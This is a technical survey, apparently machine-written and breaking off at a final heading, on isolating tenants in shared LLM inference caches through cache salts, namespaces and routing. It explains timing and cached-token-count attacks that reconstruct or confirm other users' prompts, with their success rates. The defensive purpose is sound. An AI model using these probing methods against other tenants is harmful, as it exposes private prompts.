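# Defences for Shared LLM Inference Caches: Separating Users, Protecting Cache Integrity, and What Has Been Tested

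## How inference caches are shared, and what can leak or be poisoned

An inference cache stores intermediate results or finished answers so that a service running a large language model (LLM) can skip work it has already done for an earlier request. The savings are large because many requests begin with the same instructions, examples or documents. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201*, caching cuts the wait for the first piece of an answer by up to 80% and the cost of input tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for) by up to 90%.

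A service can share one cache among many tenants, which are customers, organisations or users whose data it must keep private from each other. Sharing gives every request more entries to reuse, but one tenant may learn what another has sent or receive something wrong that another has stored. Most defences lose part of the speed gained by sharing, and how much they lose depends on how the cache finds its entries.

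### From prompt to first token

A standard transformer model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key array and a value array, called KV tensors, which are used in the computation for later tokens. Serving engines keep these tensors in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them at every decoding step. They take up a lot of memory, roughly 1 MB per token according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

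The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) splits a user's total wait into the TTFT and the gaps between later tokens. The TTFT mostly reflects queueing and prefill, while the gaps mostly reflect decoding, so anything that shortens prefill also shortens the TTFT.

A token's KV tensors depend on every token before it and on none after it, so the two "do"s in "How do you do?", an example from Wu and colleagues, have different tensors. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens have the same tensors until their first differing token. If an engine has kept the tensors from the earlier prompt, it can skip prefill for the shared tokens in the later one without changing the output. A store of tensors reused this way is called a prefix cache.

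### How each kind of cache decides on a match

vLLM, an open-source serving engine, cuts a prompt into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and stores the KV tensors of each block under a key. The key is a hash, a short fingerprint computed by a function H, and the hashes form a chain:

h_0 = H(tokens of block 0)

h_j = H(h_{j-1}, tokens of block j), for j ≥ 1

The input to each hash includes the previous hash, so h_j identifies the whole prompt up to the end of block j. For a new prompt, the engine computes the chain of hashes and looks up each block in order until the first cache miss. According to vLLM's design page, *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine caches only full blocks.

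Suppose tenants A and B use the same application, which puts a 40-token preamble before each user's input, and each complete prompt is 70 tokens long. A's request arrives first and fills the cache. The system then handles B's request as follows.

| Block | Tokens | Content | B's lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–15 | preamble | hit |
| 1 | 16–31 | preamble | hit |
| 2 | 32–47 | last 8 preamble tokens, then 8 private ones | miss |
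| 3 | 48–63 | private text | miss |
| none | 64–69 | private text, too short to fill a block | no entry |

B reuses 32 tokens and the engine computes the other 38, including eight preamble tokens that share a block with private text. Block 3 would miss even if A and B had typed the same sixteen tokens there, because h_3 depends on h_2, which differs between them. An early difference therefore prevents much more reuse than a late one. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that with a preamble of 2,119 tokens, a difference at token 1,990 leaves 124 blocks reusable, while a difference at token 5 leaves none.

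This chain does not record who sent the tokens. The usual way to add that is a cache salt, a value mixed into the key. If B sends a prompt whose first 48 tokens match A's, block 2 also hits, and B can tell from the faster reply that someone recently sent those eight private tokens.

SGLang, another open-source engine, stores the same KV tensors in a radix tree. Each path from the root represents a sequence of tokens, and prompts share a path until they diverge. A match can therefore end at any token, so B would reuse all 40 preamble tokens instead of 32. Finer matching saves more computation but also leaks more, because each additional token that agrees lengthens the match. Commercial services tend to match more coarsely than either engine. On OpenAI's API, a match needs at least 1,024 tokens and grows in steps of 128.

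An exact-response cache is simpler. Applications and gateways use it to store a finished answer under the complete prompt. It returns that answer only when a new prompt matches the stored one byte for byte, so even one extra space causes a miss.

Before prefill, the engine represents each image in a multimodal prompt as a run of identical placeholder tokens, so hashing only the tokens would not distinguish two images that fill the same number of placeholders. vLLM therefore adds a hash of the image to the key of each prefix-cache block that contains the image's placeholders. The cache still stores KV tensors, but a match requires both the same tokens and the same image hash.

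A semantic cache can reuse an answer for a question that is worded differently. It stores each answer with an embedding of its question, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a new question arrives, the cache finds the nearest stored embedding and, if the similarity passes a threshold, returns the old answer without running the model. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "give me suggestions for a comedy movie" and "recommend a comedy movie". Hits return in milliseconds, while misses can take several seconds, a much larger gap than a prefix cache produces.

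### Who shares a cache with whom

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of sharing: per user, per organisation, and global, where any customer's request can match any other's. In September and October 2024, the team tested 17 API providers by comparing response times for prompts it had already sent with those for random prompts. It detected caching at eight and global sharing at seven. At least five providers made changes after the team reported its findings.

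Large providers now separate caches by paying account, or close to it. OpenAI states that organisations do not share prompt caches, and Microsoft states the same of Azure subscriptions. This protects customers only if the provider can tell them apart. Many customers reach a model through a relay, a gateway that authenticates its own customers and forwards their requests, often under a single credential, so the provider treats them as one account. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None tied each customer to a separate upstream credential by default, and under a shared credential all five let one customer's request read cache state that another customer had created. On the commercial relay OpenRouter, the study found such reads for 12 of the 28 model labels it tested. Global cache sharing has shrunk since 2024, but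 relays have partly reintroduced sharing among their own customers, whom the provider's isolation cannot separate.

### Leakage, poisoning and the attacker

In a cache leak, information passes from the victim to the attacker. The victim's request leaves an entry in the shared cache, and the attacker's request either hits or misses that entry. The attacker can observe some difference between a hit and a miss. If that difference is in response time, the leak is a timing side channel.

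In cache poisoning, an attacker plants an entry that the cache later serves to someone else as a correct result. Planting an entry is easy because every ordinary request writes to the cache, but getting a victim's request to match it is harder. In a prefix cache with sound keys, a match means identical tokens, which give the right KV tensors no matter who sent them first. Poisoning such a cache requires a key collision, in which the cache treats two different inputs as the same entry. According to vLLM, collisions can cause undefined behaviour or even leak private information between tenants. A semantic cache can be poisoned without a collision because it deliberately matches different questions and returns a finished answer, so the attacker only needs to plant a question close enough to the victim's.

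Work on both risks generally assumes that the attacker is an ordinary paying user with no access to the server. Yan and Zhang's attacker can open several accounts, send any prompts, time every piece of the replies and push old entries out of the cache with filler requests, but cannot read other users' prompts or inspect KV tensors. Wu and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the engine's default settings and the tokenizer, both of which are usually public. Minimum lengths for caching are not much of an obstacle. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public prefixes from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceed 1,024 tokens before any private text begins.

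### Four uses of a leak, and what each costs

An attacker who can tell cache hits from misses can pursue four goals. The table follows Addagada's classification and leaves out the repeated measurements needed because timing is noisy.

| Goal | What the attacker already holds | Requests per target |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct unknown text | nothing, or the template around it | from a handful per token to about 10^83 per block |
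| Pick among known candidates | a list of candidates | up to the length of the list |
| Confirm one value | the value and the text around it | one |
| Enumerate a list | the list | one per entry |

The enormous range in the top row comes from how many tokens the cache matches at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a block of 16 unknown tokens has 152,000^16 possible contents, about 10^83, and an attacker probing a block cache can't detect a partly correct guess. Addagada uses the same formula, vocabulary size to the power of the unknown length, for reconstruction in general. This overestimates the guesses needed when the cache matches single tokens, because the attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next. The worst case is then a sum (16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million) instead of a product. Real text is also predictable. Song and colleagues used a language model to propose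 likely continuations and needed 5.57 guesses per recovered token on average.

Templates further reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs, whatever the block size. If an application's prompt reads "Show transactions for account … in …", everyone who uses the application knows all of it except the fields. An eight-digit account number leaves 10^8 possibilities, and knowing the branch prefix reduces that to between 10^4 and 10^6. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes only one request. An attacker may therefore be unable to reconstruct prompts from a cache but still be able to check a specific guess easily under the same settings, and enlarging the blocks does not prevent that check.

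Confirmation alone can be useful because it can show that a confidential system prompt is in active use, that a purported leak of one is genuine, or that somebody is processing a particular document. Sun and colleagues note that it never identifies the account. It also covers only the period before the cache entry expires. Reconstruction also requires precise feedback, stable routing to the same cache, and an entry that survives many dependent requests. On one production route, Sun and colleagues reconstructed eight consecutive positions of a test text they had planted themselves.

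Enumeration is less reliable when the list of candidates is long, because most entries will not be in the cache. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, built a test that gave one false "cached" result in 782 trials. Using the statistical upper bound on that error rate, they calculate that a positive result is correct with a probability of at least 0.62 if one candidate in a hundred is cached, but only at least 0.14 if one in a thousand is. The method is much more reliable for choosing among a few candidates. When a victim's question had retrieved one of four known Wikipedia passages, and the attacker knew when the victim had asked, it identified the right passage in 85% to 97% of cases.

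### PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch

Most timing defences are tested against one or more of three attacks, all published by early 2025. The attacks' headline success rates are not comparable, although they appear to be.

PromptPeek, the attack in Wu and colleagues' paper, reconstructs prompts on SGLang token by token. It uses the order in which replies come back, because SGLang's scheduler can serve the request with the longest cached match first. The paper reports success rates of 95% with no background knowledge, 98% when recovering a template and 99% when recovering the input to a known template. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. Of 180 prompts from a prompt marketplace, attacked without background knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 56 in full and 102 in part, which the paper counts as an 87% success rate. The number of requests needed also varies widely. Recovering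 four fields of a known template (gender, age, weight and height) took 60 requests in total, while the single token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

Later papers use the name EarlyBird for the 2024 attack by Song and colleagues, also on SGLang. The attack recovered individual tokens with 89.0% accuracy, using about 111 requests per token, including repeated timings. This accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a whole prompt the attack can recover. In the 100 most successful cases out of 200 victim prompts, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens.

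*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from a known template. Against a medical question-answering service, it recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases and the exact description of symptoms in 13.5%. The other part of the attack targets semantic caches in legal services, and it recovered the meaning of a query, though not the wording, in 43% to 100% of cases.

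A fall from 95% to zero for one attack is therefore not directly comparable to a fall from 62% to zero for another. Simulated results make comparison harder still. Addagada lists all three attacks at 100% against an unprotected cache, but explains that this figure follows from how the simulation is built and is not an empirical finding. Engines have also changed. vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts single-token blocks, which rules out token-by-token recovery there, but guessing the field of a known template is as easy as before.

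### How readable the signal is

On an NVIDIA A100 running Qwen2.5-7B under vLLM, Addagada measured a time to first token of 149.6 ms when the engine had to compute a 2,119-token prefix and 32.8 ms when the prefix was cached. With a 1,447-token prefix, the times were 104.1 ms and 38.7 ms. The same experiment on an Apple laptop chip, with a different engine, a smaller model and 781 shared tokens, gave 1,861 ms without the cached prefix and 173 ms with it, so the gap comes from prefix caching itself, not from vLLM in particular. The A100 times come from the server's own counters, so they exclude the network delay a real attacker would also see.

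For the longer prefix on the A100, caching saves about 0.055 ms per token, close to the 0.045 ms that Song and colleagues calculate for a 7-billion-parameter model on the same GPU at full utilisation. A cached 16-token block therefore saves less than a millisecond, which can be enough to reveal a cache hit on a quiet local network. With a 70-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues detected 88% of single-token hits from one timing, with 10% false alarms, and 99% from ten timings, with 0.3% false alarms.

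How reliably timing reveals a cache hit depends on prefix length, model size, hardware and load. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between the distributions of hit times and miss times, meaning the area under both curves. With no overlap, a single timing always distinguishes a hit from a miss, and with full overlap, timing is useless. Longer shared prefixes and larger models both reduced the overlap. A 70-billion-parameter Llama on two H100 GPUs showed a clear gap at shorter prefixes than smaller models did, while a half-billion-parameter model showed hardly any gap. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama, the gap was narrower on the H100 than on the slower A100, because the H100 processes a miss faster. Load had the largest effect. As requests per second rose, queueing and batching delays outweighed the time saved by a hit, until hits and misses became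 nearly indistinguishable for every model tested.

On a busy server, an attacker can learn little from the timing of a single request, but much more from the requests queued behind it. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on one vLLM instance at a quarter to half of its capacity and tried to tell whether a 1,024-token text was cached. They score a test by its advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. The TTFT of the probing request itself gave an advantage between -0.03 and 0.19, close to guessing. However, the engine works through its queue in steps, so a cache hit also moves every request waiting behind it forward. On an idle engine, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. By timing their own queued requests instead of the probe, Sun and Xiao reached an advantage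 of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more at up to half of capacity. The advantage fell at higher loads, mainly because the victim's entries had left the cache by then, and it was lower on some other GPUs. The overlap that Pennas and colleagues measured is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, because it covers only one way of reading the channel.

Some services report how many prompt tokens came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't need to infer cache hits from response times. In a sample usage record published by OpenAI, a field returned with the response lists 1,920 of the prompt's 2,006 tokens as cached. Sun and colleagues relied mainly on such counts for their relay tests. Where tenants share a cache and the API reports these counts, delaying replies does not hide cache hits.

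## Giving each tenant a separate prefix-cache namespace

The most direct defence against cache leaks is to stop one tenant's requests from matching another's entries. An attacker's guesses about another tenant's prompt then always miss, so response times and cached-token counts can't reveal a hit. A namespace is the part of a cache that only one tenant or group can match. Pennas and colleagues compare six defences, including their own, and three of them isolate each user in this way. A tenant can still reuse everything from its own earlier requests, although Pennas and colleagues describe such isolation as disabling prefix sharing entirely.

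### Salting the first block

vLLM separates namespaces by adding a cache salt, s, to the hash of a prompt's first block:

h_0 = H(s, tokens of block 0)

The engine computes the later hashes as usual. Each one includes the previous hash, so a different salt changes every key in the chain.

Tenants A and B have the same 40-token preamble and 70-token prompts as before, but now they also have the salts s_A and s_B. A's request still arrives first.

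| Block | Content | B's lookup without salts | B's lookup with separate salts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | preamble | hit | miss |
| 1 | preamble | hit | miss |
| 2 | last 8 preamble tokens, then 8 private ones | miss | miss |
| 3 | private text | miss | miss |

The engine now computes all 70 of B's tokens instead of 38, and it stores the tensors for the first two blocks twice. But B can no longer confirm a guess at A's private tokens in block 2, because right and wrong guesses both miss from block 0 onwards. If B repeats a guess, it hits the entry created by its own first attempt, whether or not the guess was right.

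This works as long as H never gives two different inputs the same hash and B cannot send a request that carries s_A. vLLM has used SHA-256 by default since version 0.11 to avoid collisions, so in practice the isolation depends on who can use which salt. If both conditions hold, B cannot hit A's entries on any model or GPU, at any prefix length, and no timing experiment is needed to show this.

Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, also salts its cache. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, compare the salt to an invisible first word on every prompt. Addagada points out that an application that puts a visible tenant identifier near the start of each prompt is already almost fully isolated, without any change to the engine. However, the model has to read the identifier, and an attacker who controls the start of the prompt can copy it.

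### The same separation in a radix tree

Addagada proposes giving each tenant a separate root in a radix-tree cache. A lookup starts at the requesting tenant's root and follows only the branches below it, so it never reaches another tenant's tokens.

SGLang gets the same result with a single root, according to *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, an independent walkthrough of the engine's source code. A request can carry a label called extra_key, which holds a cache salt or the name of a fine-tuned adapter. At each step down the tree, the engine looks for a child that matches both the label and the next token, or the next page of tokens if the cache is paged. A's and B's identical preambles therefore start on different branches, and B's reuse falls from 40 tokens to none. Sharing the root reveals nothing because it holds no tensors.

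The engine has to apply the label both when it stores entries and when it looks them up. Otherwise, unsalted requests could retrieve tensors stored by salted ones. The SGLang code reproduced in a guide on Mintlify passes the label when it inserts a finished request into the cache.

### Where vLLM's cache_salt came from

In response to published timing attacks, vLLM contributor dr75 proposed an optional request field for the salt in April 2025 (*Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*). The proposal compared using one salt for the whole request with giving each message its own, which would let tenants share a system prompt but not the messages after it. dr75 preferred separate salts in the long run but suggested starting with a single one, because that only requires changing the first block.

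Maintainers merged the single-salt version on 30 April. During review, one of them asked why the salt was not in every block, and dr75 (2025) replied that the hash chain already carries it there. Another reviewer wondered whether salts would add much, since vLLM already started its hashes from a new random number at each launch. The reviewer withdrew the question after reading the attack paper. All tenants on a server share that random number, so without salts, their identical prompts still get identical keys.

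The public security notice, CVE-2025-46570, followed in late May. It is based on a test of vLLM 0.5.1 running a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100, with blocks of just two tokens. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reports an AUC of 0.571 when prompts shared one token and 0.99 when they shared eight. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen cache hit looks faster than a randomly chosen miss, so 0.5 means guessing.

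The value of 0.571 is close to guessing, so the notice overstates it by presenting it as enough for an attacker to "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses. A value this low would be expected if vLLM stores only full blocks, because a single shared token cannot fill a two-token block. The figure for eight tokens is strong evidence of a leak, but in an old version and with blocks an eighth of the usual size. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, partly because the attack is highly complex.

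Both notices list the flaw as fixed in version 0.9.0, but the fix is the new field, which has no effect until someone fills it in. Under dr75's proposal, requests without a salt keep sharing one global cache, as before. An operator who upgrades and changes nothing else has the same side channel as on 0.8.5, and a vulnerability scanner that checks only version numbers will not detect it.

### What happens when nobody sends a salt

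The other engines work in much the same way. According to NVIDIA's *KV Cache System*, requests in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, reuse each other's blocks by default, and a salt is optional. The engine also reuses partially matching blocks unless the operator turns this off, so an attacker in the same namespace may not have to guess a whole block correctly. chang-l (2025) added the salt in August 2025, citing the vLLM proposal, and included tests to check that it controls reuse.

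LMCache extends an engine's cache into ordinary server memory and remote storage. According to its documentation on storage quotas, it treats a missing salt as an empty one, so all unsalted traffic forms a single group. In the SGLang code, requests without a label likewise match each other on tokens alone.

Systems differ in how they handle an empty or unsupported salt. TensorRT-LLM rejects an empty salt, so a gateway that fails to supply the tenant's name gets an error. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for distributing requests over many engine instances, treats an empty salt as no salt and processes the request in the common pool. vLLM nearly had a similar problem because the original change covered only its newer engine. A contributor, dr75, realised that people using the older engine could send a salt and never learn that it had no effect. The older engine now returns an error.

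### Who has to set the salt

An engine receives a salt as a plain string and has no way of knowing whether the sender is entitled to it. The component that authenticates customers has to choose it, usually a gateway in front of the engine. Addagada gives a way of doing this in KVGov, a proposed set of controls for shared caches that also includes audits and screening for personal data. The salt works as follows:

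1. The service authenticates the request and establishes which tenant, p, sent it.
2. It computes a salt σ_p = HMAC(K, p), where K is a secret kept on the server. An HMAC is a keyed hash, and nobody can work out its value without the key.
3. The engine computes the first block's hash as h_0 = H(σ_p, tokens of block 0) and continues the chain as usual.

The same tenant always gets the same salt, so the tenant can reuse its cache entries in later sessions, and the service does not have to store a list of salts. Replacing K gives every tenant a new salt, which in effect empties the cache.

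In a Python benchmark run 10,000 times on a laptop, computing the HMAC took a median of 1.6 microseconds, against 0.3 for a plain hash. The extra 1.3 microseconds are about 0.004% of the 32.8 ms that Addagada measured for a cached prompt on an A100. The exact figure means little for a production gateway, but one small hash per request takes little time on any machine. Separate namespaces add delay mainly because tenants can no longer reuse each other's cached prefixes.

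Addagada tested the protection itself only in simulation, where a salted lookup can never match another tenant's entry, so the 0% success rate for all three attacks adds nothing to the hash argument. Only a test of a particular deployment can show whether it gets the right salt to the right place.

#### Letting clients choose

dr75's proposal lets clients generate their own salts, and calls for 256 random bits. A client that does this well is protected from everyone who doesn't know the value, even if the operator has set nothing up. The trouble is that the protection then depends on each client. Those that leave the field out share the global pool. A group that shares one salt can reuse each other's entries, but every member can also probe the others, and shutting out a former member means changing the salt for all of them.

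Guessable salts are a more serious problem. NVIDIA's documentation for TensorRT-LLM suggests using a user ID, a tenant ID or a hash string as the salt. A user ID is fine if the gateway sets the salt and discards any value the client sends, because an attacker who knows the victim's ID still can't submit it. If clients can set the salt, anyone who knows the ID can probe the victim's namespace as though there were no salt. Hashing the ID without a secret key doesn't help, since the attacker can compute the same hash.

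A salt set by the server doesn't strictly have to be secret. Deriving it with an HMAC still helps if an attacker bypasses the gateway and reaches the engine directly, because the attacker can't work out the victim's salt from the victim's name alone.

A provider can also accept salts from clients and limit where they apply. *Prefix caching*, T-Systems' documentation for its hosted models, uses "contract-4711" as an example salt. This would be a poor choice on a bare vLLM server, because there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers to try. T-Systems matches custom salts only within the customer's own project, so an outsider gains nothing by guessing one, though a colleague in the same project still could.

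#### When the operator is the attacker

A salt supplied by the server does not protect tenants from the server's operator. Verma and Servan-Schreiber describe this problem for Tinfoil, which promises customers that it cannot see their prompts because its models run in hardware-protected environments called secure enclaves. Tinfoil still knows its customers' API keys, because it bills them. If the namespace depended on the API key alone, Tinfoil could submit guesses at a customer's prompts under that customer's key and time the replies.

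The company's software therefore generates a secret on the customer's side and encrypts it so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave derives the namespace from the secret and the authenticated customer identity. Another customer who learned the secret could not derive the same namespace because their identity would be different, and the operator could not derive it without the secret. The secret stays the same between sessions, so a programmer who starts a new session with a coding agent can still reuse the cached project instructions.

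Customers who neither use Tinfoil's software nor send a secret get a salt derived from their API key. This protects them from other customers, but not from Tinfoil. Protection from the operator also depends on the enclave being secure. Verma and Servan-Schreiber describe the design without reporting any attack tests or timings.

### Routers and storage have to use it too

Other components between the gateway and the GPU often make their own decisions about cached prefixes. A large service runs many copies of a model, each with its own cache, and a router sends each request to a copy that already holds its prefix when possible. Tinfoil also bases this choice on the customer's secret and a second secret that only Tinfoil knows, so customers cannot predict which copy will serve them and overload it.

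A router that ignores the salt could undo some of the isolation even if the engines behind it are set up correctly. It might match B's guess to text cached by a particular copy of the model and send the request there. The engine would not reuse the cached text, but B may be able to tell which copy answered. Dynamo, for instance, can include the worker's ID in a response on request. Dynamo uses the salt for routing, though, so this is a risk for routers that don't and not a known flaw in Dynamo.

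In Dynamo, a gateway can put the tenant's identity in the x-tenant-id header, which overrides any salt in the request body. NVIDIA warns that the salt is "not an authentication or authorization mechanism", so the gateway has to verify the identity first. It also has to remove any x-tenant-id header the client sent, or a client could impersonate another tenant.

The classification and pooling endpoints and SGLang's native generation endpoint ignore the header and read the salt only from a field in the request body. A gateway that sets only the header therefore lets the client choose the salt on those routes. With vLLM or TensorRT-LLM behind Dynamo, the salt applies to both routing and cache reuse. With SGLang, NVIDIA guarantees this for ordinary text workers in recent development builds, and updating SGLang alone is not enough to get it. The guarantee does not cover dedicated multimodal workers,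 combinations with fine-tuned adapters or storage extensions.

Salting the engine's keys does not fully separate tenants if an offload tier below the GPU indexes tensors by content alone. B's request misses on the GPU, but the tier finds A's tensors for the same text, so B still gets a faster reply. LMCache avoids this by making the salt part of each entry's identity.

The salt then appears in plain text in the names of the stored objects, next to a hash derived from the content. Cao (2026), in *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache*, acknowledges that even if the tensors are encrypted, anyone who can list the storage can see which tenant stored what and can spot content that two tenants have in common. Storage administrators can also read a salt that was meant to be secret, and if they can send requests straight to the engine, they can use it to probe the tenant's namespace. Cao suggests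 replacing the salt with a pseudonym when a request arrives and salting the content hash, but LMCache does not do this yet.

### Who can still probe whom

A namespace protects its members from outsiders but not from each other, so how much it helps depends on how many people share it. According to Verma and Servan-Schreiber, OpenAI and Anthropic set the boundary at the organisation or the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. T-Systems sets it at the API key unless the customer asks for something else.

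| Namespace | Where it applies | Who can still probe whom |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | vLLM without salts; T-Systems on request | any customer can probe any other |
| Subscription or organisation | Azure; OpenAI; T-Systems on request | everyone who uses the account can probe everyone else on it |
| API key | T-Systems by default; Tinfoil if the client sends no secret | people and applications behind the same key can probe each other |
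| Custom salt within a project | T-Systems on request | anyone in the project who knows or guesses the salt |
| One user, identified by the provider | services that salt by user ID | other users cannot, but the operator can |
| One user, with a client-held secret | Tinfoil by default | only someone with both the secret and access to the account |

If a company has one account with a provider, an engineer there could check whether the personnel department has recently sent a particular letter to the model, provided both use the same model and the engineer can reproduce everything that precedes the letter in the prompt. The check would fail if each department had its own key and each key had its own namespace.

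An application's end users can be as exposed as a relay's customers. A firm that runs a chatbot for thousands of people often sends all their requests under a single API key, so one user can probe the cache for another's prompts.

Only the application or relay can fix this, because only it can distinguish between its users. Where the provider accepts a salt within the account, as T-Systems does, the application can send a different one for each user. Elsewhere it can use several keys, if the provider separates caches by key, or put a random identifier for each user at the very start of the prompt. If the identifier comes after the shared instructions, the cache entries for those instructions remain shared, which may be acceptable, but so do the entries for any private text placed before the identifier.

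W&B's hosted models cache prefixes automatically and reuse them for later requests on the same backend. W&B gives customers more of the responsibility for isolation, which they control through cache_salt. Before sending anything confidential, customers of such a service should check what happens if they leave the salt out.

T-Systems also lets customers keep an individual request out of the cache by setting the save_cache field to false, which is useful for a sensitive prompt that nobody will send again. Caching is on by default. T-Systems reports cached-token counts, so everyone inside a namespace can see hits directly.

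### Effects through memory and load

Tenants with separate salts usually still share GPU memory. vLLM keeps all blocks that no request is using in a single queue and, when it needs space, evicts the least recently used one, regardless of which tenant it belongs to. A burst of long prompts from one tenant can therefore evict another's entries and slow down that tenant's next request. SGLang's tree also has one pool of removable branches for all labels, but an operator can choose among seven rules for which to remove first.

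If B's own prefix was in the cache a minute ago and is gone now, B can infer that other tenants have probably been busy. B learns something about the volume of their traffic but nothing about their text, because B cannot look up their entries. For most tenants that is a much smaller leak than a confirmed account number, though an attacker might still want to know when a competitor's system becomes active.

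Operators can limit how far tenants crowd each other out. LMCache supports a storage quota for each salt, such as 10.5 GB for one tenant and 5 GB for all unsalted traffic. A tenant can exceed its quota for about a second before LMCache removes the excess. The quotas apply only to LMCache's own store, so the engine can still evict one tenant's blocks from the GPU to make room for another's. TensorRT-LLM gives each block a priority between 0 and 100 and evicts the lowest first. This can protect an important tenant's blocks, but if customers can set priorities themselves, one of them can keep its blocks in memory while the others' are evicted.

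Load can also leak information. Sun and Xiao showed that a cache hit lets all the requests waiting behind it start sooner, and salts do not change the order of the queue. When A's request hits A's own entries, B's requests behind it should therefore finish sooner. B might be able to tell from this whether A is continuing an earlier conversation or starting a new one, but not what the conversation says. The hash argument covers only which entries a request can match, so it cannot be used to estimate how clear that signal would be between salted tenants. To remove these effects, an operator would have to give a tenant its own memory and its own queue, which in practice means a separate copy of the engine.

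## What separation costs, and how common prefixes can stay shared

Separating tenants costs a service only the reuse that used to cross between them. A request loses nothing if its own tenant has recently sent the same prefix. Let x be the number of prompt tokens that the engine could have taken from another tenant's entries but can't find in the tenant's own namespace, and let t be the prefill time per token. Then:

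extra prefill time = t × x

In Addagada's timings for Qwen2.5-7B on an A100, t was about 0.055 ms for the longer prefix and 0.045 ms for the shorter one, so the formula is only approximate.

Suppose a service puts the same 2,000-token system prompt before every customer's question. If all customers share one cache, that prompt is almost always in it. With separate namespaces, a customer's first request has to compute the prompt again, which takes 2,000 × 0.055 ms = 110 ms. Later requests reuse the customer's own copy until the engine evicts it. A customer who asks one question a day will probably wait the extra 110 ms every time, while one who sends 20 questions in a row waits only on the first, an average of 5.5 ms per question.

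The copies also take up memory. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *KVCache Cache in the Wild* that the KV tensors of a 16-token block take up 0.875 MB for Qwen2-7B, a closely related model. At that rate, one copy of the system prompt takes about 109 MB, and a thousand customers' copies take about 109 GB, more than the 80 GB on Addagada's A100. The engine would have to evict some copies early, and those customers would wait the 110 ms again.

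In a chat service with no common prompt, a user might be sending 3,000 tokens of earlier conversation with each new question by the tenth message. Those tokens are already in the user's own namespace from the previous turn, so x is zero and separation adds no delay. If the service had a 200-token common prompt, separation would add 11 ms to the first message and nothing to the rest.

The extra work also reduces how many requests a GPU can handle. In Yan and Zhang's model, isolation divides the server's maximum throughput by 1 + hp/w, where w is the average GPU time per request under free sharing, h is the share of requests that lose a prefix, and p is the time needed to recompute it. Long answers increase w, so a service that writes essays loses a smaller share of its throughput than one that reads long documents and replies with a single word.

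### How much reuse crosses users

The most direct production evidence comes from two Alibaba cloud request logs, from December 2024 and February 2025, which Wang, Han and their co-authors studied. One log came from consumer chatbots and similar services, and the other from businesses using the API. With an unlimited cache, 62% of the blocks in the consumer log and 54% in the API log could have come from an earlier request. Most users' hits came from their own requests, and Wang and colleagues describe hits across users as "extremely low".

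In the API log, fewer than 0.1% of requests continued a conversation, and single-turn requests produced 97% of the hits because customers' programs repeatedly send the same system prompt. 80% of the reuse came within 10 seconds, so a customer's own copy would usually still be cached.

The finding about users is based on a heat map of cache hits between pairs of users, with no overall percentage. Hits on one widely used system prompt would be spread over thousands of faint cells, so their total could be larger than it looks on the map. The logs also come from a single provider.

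Users in the API log are business customers, some of which may serve thousands of people. The log therefore suggests that a provider can separate its paying customers without losing many cache hits. A customer that separates its own end users would probably lose many, because those users all share the system prompt that produces most of the hits.

Public datasets show much more overlap. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, report these reuse rates as the motivation for SafeKV, a system that isolates only the text it considers sensitive:

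| Dataset | Reuse across users | Reuse within a user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Multitasks | 63.1% | none |
| ShareGPT V3 | 25.5% | 7.1% |
| Multiturn Chat | 9.5% | 31.5% |

Pennas and colleagues cite these results with the two columns apparently swapped, as 9–60% within users and up to 30% across them.

These rates are weaker evidence about real traffic than the Alibaba logs. The table's caption refers to sessions, not users, so two conversations by the same person may count as two users. ShareGPT also lacks user IDs and request times, and without the times nobody can tell whether an entry would still have been in the cache. The figures show how much text overlaps in each collection, which is roughly the most that sharing could save.

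How much reuse isolation would lose seems to depend more on the type of application than on the overall hit rate. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) compared 15 workloads in *The Storage View Of KV Cache* and found nearly equal potential hit rates for RAGBench, a set of questions about retrieved documents (71%), and WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations (74%). Most of the reuse in WildChat was within a single conversation, so isolation would lose little of it. Most of the reuse in RAGBench was between sessions, but separate sessions can belong to the same user, so the amount of between-session reuse is again an upper limit on what isolation would lose.

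### What full isolation lost in tests

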